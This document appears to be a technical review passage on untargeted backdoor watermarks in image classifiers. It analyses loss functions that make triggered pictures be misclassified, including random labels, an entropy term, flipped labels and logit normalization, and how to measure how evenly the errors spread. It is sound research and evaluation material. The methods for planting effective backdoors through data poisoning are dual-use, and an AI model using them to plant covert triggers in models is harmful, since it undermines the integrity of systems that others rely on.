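In the simpler version of the watermark, each marked training picture gets a random label, drawn with equal probability from all $K$ classes, including the true one. The network then trains with ordinary cross-entropy. If it can't memorize each picture's label, the best it can do is minimize the average loss over the possible labels:

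$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{CE}(k)$$

The gradient of the average loss with respect to the logit of class $i$ is $p_i - 1/K$. Training therefore lowers the logit of any class with a probability above $1/K$ and raises the logits of classes below it. The loss is lowest when every class has probability $1/K$. Negated cross-entropy instead raises the logit of the leading wrong class fastest.

If the network labeled the marked CIFAR-10 pictures at random, a tenth would still get the correct label, so the attack's success rate would be 90%. Li and colleagues measured 92.30% on a ResNet-18. The mark lowered the true class's probability by an average of 0.76 in this network and by less than 0.01 in a network trained on unmarked data.

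### The entropy term

Random labels are easy to notice if someone inspects the marked pictures. A second version of the watermark keeps the correct labels and makes small changes to the pictures instead. Li and colleagues choose these changes so that a network trained on the data will have a high value of the following objective on marked pictures:

$$\mathrm{CE}(y) + \lambda H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

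The first term is the usual untargeted objective. The second is the entropy of the network's probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and $\ln K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely. Li and colleagues set its weight $\lambda$ to 2.

The entropy term can differ between outputs that have the same cross-entropy. When the true class, cat, has probability 0.40, the entropy is 0.94 if dog has 0.50 and lorry 0.10, but 1.09 if each has 0.30. For a given probability of the true class, entropy is highest when the rest is split evenly among the wrong classes.

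Li and colleagues point out that the two terms conflict, because entropy is highest when every class, including the true one, has probability $1/K$. At a weight of 2, however, lowering the true class's probability always increases the first term more than it reduces the second, so the objective favours an even spread over the wrong classes only.

Before Wu and Zhang reported the collapse, Li and colleagues also warned that pushing pictures away from their true label might not disperse the predictions, because a targeted attack also pushes pictures away from their true label.

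### Three kinds of dispersibility

Li and colleagues define three measures, all based on entropy. Prediction dispersibility, $D_p$, uses only the final labels. For each true class $j$, let $P^{(j)}$ be the shares of its $n_j$ pictures that receive each label. With $N$ pictures in total,

$$D_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} n_j\, H\!\left(P^{(j)}\right)$$

Sample-wise dispersibility, $D_s$, is the entropy of the network's probabilities on a single picture, averaged over all pictures. Class-wise dispersibility, $D_c$, is the entropy of the network's average probabilities over all pictures with the same true class.

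The table works out the three measures for a ten-class network and 900 pictures of cars.

| Network's output | $D_s$ | $D_c$ | $D_p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog 0.109 and every other class 0.099, on all pictures | 2.302 | 2.302 | 0 |
| One wrong class 0.109 and the rest 0.099, with each wrong class leading on 100 pictures | 2.302 | 2.303 | 2.197 |
| One wrong class certain, with each wrong class chosen on 100 pictures | 0 | 2.197 | 2.197 |
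| Frog certain on all pictures | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the network assigns nearly uniform probabilities to every picture, yet it labels every car a frog. In the third row, it labels each picture with complete certainty, and the labels are evenly spread. Uncertainty about individual pictures is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for varied errors.

The watermark's entropy term increases $D_s$, but the goal is a high $D_p$. Li and colleagues can't optimize $D_p$ directly because it depends on final labels and gives no useful gradient. Class-wise dispersibility, $D_c$, is hard to estimate from the small image batches used in training. The conference supplement to *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) proves that $D_c$ is never lower than $D_s$, because averaging several probability lists gives at least as much entropy as the lists have on average. But as the first row shows,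 neither a high $D_s$ nor a high $D_c$ guarantees a high $D_p$. The evidence that raising $D_s$ works as a substitute comes from experiments, in which $D_p$ rose when Li and colleagues increased $\lambda$.

### How far the watermark spread the errors

The table gives the prediction dispersibility of three watermarks on ResNet-18.

| Watermark | CIFAR-10 | 50 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (targeted) | 0 | 0 |
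| Untargeted, correct labels | 1.26 | 2.40 |
| Untargeted, random labels | 2.25 | 2.72 |
| Highest possible value | 2.30 | 3.91 |

These values are easier to interpret as numbers of classes. An even spread over $m$ classes has entropy $\ln m$, so a dispersibility of $D_p$ corresponds to an even spread over $e^{D_p}$ classes. On CIFAR-10, this gives 9.5 classes for random labels and 3.5 for the version with correct labels. On the ImageNet subset, the numbers are 15 and 11 out of 50. The maximum dispersibility of 3.91 is unrealistic there because the test set has only 50 pictures per class, and even perfectly random labels would give about 3.35 on average.

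The figure of 9.5 is higher than the number of wrong classes because $D_p$ includes pictures that kept their correct label. An attack that succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture could reach at most $\ln 9$, or 2.20. The measure therefore gives a better score to an attack that occasionally fails. If $s$ is the success rate and is the same for every true class, the failures can be separated out:

$$D_p = H(s,\, 1-s) + s\, D_{\text{wrong}}$$

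where $D_{\text{wrong}}$ is the dispersibility of the wrong labels alone. It comes to 2.15 for random labels and 1.04 for correct labels, equivalent to 8.6 and 2.8 of the nine wrong classes.

Random labels nearly achieved an even spread on CIFAR-10, while the entropy term fell well short. Its score of 1.26 also came from a favourable setting, in which Li and colleagues optimized the changes for a single true class. When they optimized for all classes at once, $D_p$ fell to 0.98 and the success rate fell from 89.80% to 58.83%. Two targeted attacks that also keep the correct labels scored 0.93 and 1.01. Li and colleagues attribute these scores to the difficulty of getting every picture into the target class.

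The entropy version was also less stable. If the smallest mark is excluded, its $D_p$ on CIFAR-10 ranged from 1.10 to 1.79 depending on the mark's size, while $D_p$ with random labels stayed between 2.23 and 2.28. The largest of these marks had the highest success rate, 98.00%, and the lowest dispersibility. Li and colleagues also report considerable variation between random seeds.

Errors still do harm when they are spread over many classes. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Domain Watermark*, a follow-up that shares an author with the watermark paper, that any backdoor watermark does harm because it works by causing errors. They measure harm as the share of marked pictures that the model misclassifies. Averaged over five runs on CIFAR-10, this share was 1.00 for BadNets, 0.85 for random labels and 0.89 for the entropy version. But the measure counts every error equally, so it doesn't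 reflect the benefit Li and colleagues wanted, which was to stop outsiders from choosing which wrong label the model gives.

### Flipped labels

Wu and Zhang repaired the collapsing backdoor by changing two parts of the loss. One is the one-hot label, in which they swap the zeros and ones, so that every wrong class gets a 1. Leaving out their other change for the moment, the loss on triggered pictures is

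$$L = -\sum_{j \neq y} \log p_j$$

This loss is closely related to random relabelling. If each picture got a random wrong label, the average cross-entropy would be $L$ divided by $K-1$. The flipped label includes all the wrong labels at once, so the network doesn't have to learn their average from many noisy examples. Unlike Li and colleagues' random labels, it also leaves out the true class.

The loss has a single optimum, with probability zero for the true class and $1/(K-1)$ for each wrong class. For a fixed $p_y$, the probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1 - p_y$, and the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities is largest when they are equal. The loss also falls as $p_y$ falls, so the optimal $p_y$ is zero. A network with finite logits can only approach this optimum.

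This loss heavily penalizes concentrating probability on one wrong class. With ten classes and a true-class probability of zero, spreading the probability evenly over the nine wrong classes gives a loss of 19.8, while putting 0.99 on one of them and dividing the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other eight gives 53.5. Negated cross-entropy is the same in both cases.

The gradient is $(K-1)p_y$ on the true class's logit and $(K-1)p_j - 1$ on a wrong class's logit. For the cat picture with probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, a training step lowers the cat logit by 1.28, raises the dog logit by 0.42 and raises the lorry logit by 0.86. Lorry's logit rises more than dog's, so flipped labels reduce the leading wrong class's advantage, whereas RCE preserves it and negated cross-entropy increases it.

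### Logit normalization

The other change limits the size of the logits. The method dates from Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, who wanted networks to be less confident on pictures unlike their training data. To stop cross-entropy training from continually enlarging the logits, Wei and colleagues divide them by their Euclidean norm and by a temperature $\tau$ before applying softmax:

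$$\tilde{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{z}{\tau \lVert z \rVert}\right)$$

The divided logits always have norm $1/\tau$, so the network can lower the loss only by changing their proportions. On CIFAR-10, the average norm of the original logits was 12.80 after ordinary training and 1.48 after training with normalization, while accuracy was about 94.7% in both cases.

Wu and Zhang apply the flipped label to these normalized probabilities. With ten classes and a temperature of 1, the best normalized logits are −0.949 for the true class and 0.105 for each wrong class. The true class keeps a probability of

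$$\frac{e^{-0.949}}{e^{-0.949} + 9e^{0.105}} \approx 0.037$$

and each wrong class gets about 0.107. Without normalization, the true class could approach zero. Normalization also limits how confident the network can be in any class. At this temperature, no class can have a probability above 0.24, whatever the label.

The limit depends strongly on the temperature. Wei and colleagues prefer low temperatures because at high ones the lowest possible loss is far above zero, which makes training harder. They used 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which gives the normalized logits a norm of 25 and allows a single class to have a probability within about $3 \times 10^{-11}$ of 1. At this temperature, normalization still keeps the logits bounded, but it doesn't prevent very confident predictions during training.

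### Which change spreads the errors?

Wu and Zhang argue that limiting the logits is "not enough" by itself, so they add the flipped label. They did not test either change without the other, so their results can't show how much each contributes. They also did not publish their temperature.

Mathematically, the flipped label is the better choice. It makes an even spread over the wrong classes optimal, with or without normalization. It also prevents overconfidence in any one wrong class, because the loss pushes down every wrong class whose probability is above $1/(K-1)$. Unlike negated cross-entropy, this loss has a lower bound.

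Normalization alone would have a less consistent effect. At a fixed logit norm, negated cross-entropy favours a single wrong class once the norm exceeds about 6 (a temperature below about 0.17). Adding normalization to this loss might therefore spread the probabilities at a temperature of 1 but would favour a single wrong class at 0.04. The flipped label can fix the problem without any limit on the logits, which undercuts the claim that overconfidence is the main cause of the collapse.

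A fair test would train four networks, one for each combination of loss (negated cross-entropy or flipped labels) and normalization (with or without), and repeat the normalized runs at several temperatures. If flipped labels without normalization spread the errors just as well, normalization would be unnecessary. If the predicted labels still collapsed onto one class, the size of the logits would affect the result in a way that can't be seen from the optimum of the loss.

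Even the flipped label does not reward different predictions on different pictures. Its loss is lowest when all nine wrong classes have equal probability, so very small differences decide which class the network predicts. Suppose a network gives frog a probability of 0.12 and the other eight wrong classes 0.11 each on every car picture. The loss is only 0.003 above the minimum of 19.775, yet the network labels every car a frog. The final labels spread evenly only if these small differences vary from picture to picture, so researchers have to measure the spread.

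### Results of the repair

Wu and Zhang's attack succeeded on nearly every triggered picture and barely changed accuracy on clean ones. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 93.49%, compared with 93.91% without a backdoor. The dispersibility scores (DS) look high partly because DS can't fall below 0.70 with 10 classes or about 0.90 with 100. The fourth column of the table rescales each score so that the minimum becomes 0 and an even spread becomes 1. The last column gives the number of classes that would produce the same DS if they shared the errors evenly.

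| Dataset | Success rate | DS | Rescaled DS | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 classes) | 99.99% | 0.907 | 0.69 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 99.79% | 0.927 | 0.76 | 6.5 |
| GTSRB (43 traffic signs) | 99.94% | 0.985 | 0.90 | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 98.84% | 0.971 | 0.70 | 10 |

The raw score is higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but rescaling reverses that order. The raw CIFAR-100 score matches an even spread over only 10 of the 100 classes. The repair still helped considerably on CIFAR-10, where the collapsed network's raw score of 0.7325 rescales to 0.11, equivalent to an even spread over 1.2 classes.

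That comparison may exaggerate the improvement. The 0.7325 came from pictures of one true class, while Wu and Zhang's formula for DS pools the successful attacks from all true classes. Pooling can hide concentration within each class.

Wu and Zhang also tested versions that confine the errors to five or two chosen wrong classes. On CIFAR-100 the raw scores for 100, five and two classes were nearly the same, at 0.971, 0.976 and 0.976, but the rescaled scores were 0.70, 0.94 and 0.95. The network spread its errors much more evenly when they were confined to a few classes, a difference that is barely visible in the raw scores.

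### What to report beside the success rate

An attack that concentrates its errors can have a higher success rate than one that spreads them. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of labelling triggered CIFAR-10 pictures for an untargeted backdoor. One gave each picture a random wrong label, and the other always used the next class in the list, so planes were labelled as cars and cars as birds. The network misclassified 65.06% of triggered pictures with random labels and 92.38% with the next-class rule. It misclassified 50.88% even without a backdoor.

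Yang and colleagues used the next-class rule in their main experiments and measured only how often the labels were wrong. If a network followed this rule perfectly, $D_p$ would be zero, but the DS pooled over all ten classes would be 1.

The most informative result to report alongside a success rate is therefore a table of how many pictures of each true class received each label. The table shows whether one wrong class dominates and whether pictures of each true class tend to receive the same wrong label, and other researchers can use it to calculate any measure of spread. Studies with too many classes to print the table could publish it as a data file.

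A study that needs a single number can use $D_{\text{wrong}}$ divided by $\ln(K-1)$, which avoids most of the problems above. It leaves out failed attacks, keeps the true classes separate and runs from 0 to 1 for any number of classes. On CIFAR-10 it is about 0.98 for Li and colleagues' random labels and 0.47 for their entropy version. For the collapsed backdoor it is at most 0.26, since 890 of the 1,000 pictures ended in one class. The average can still hide one collapsed class among nine well-spread ones, so a study should also report the lowest value for any true class, along with the number of test pictures per class and the variation between training runs.
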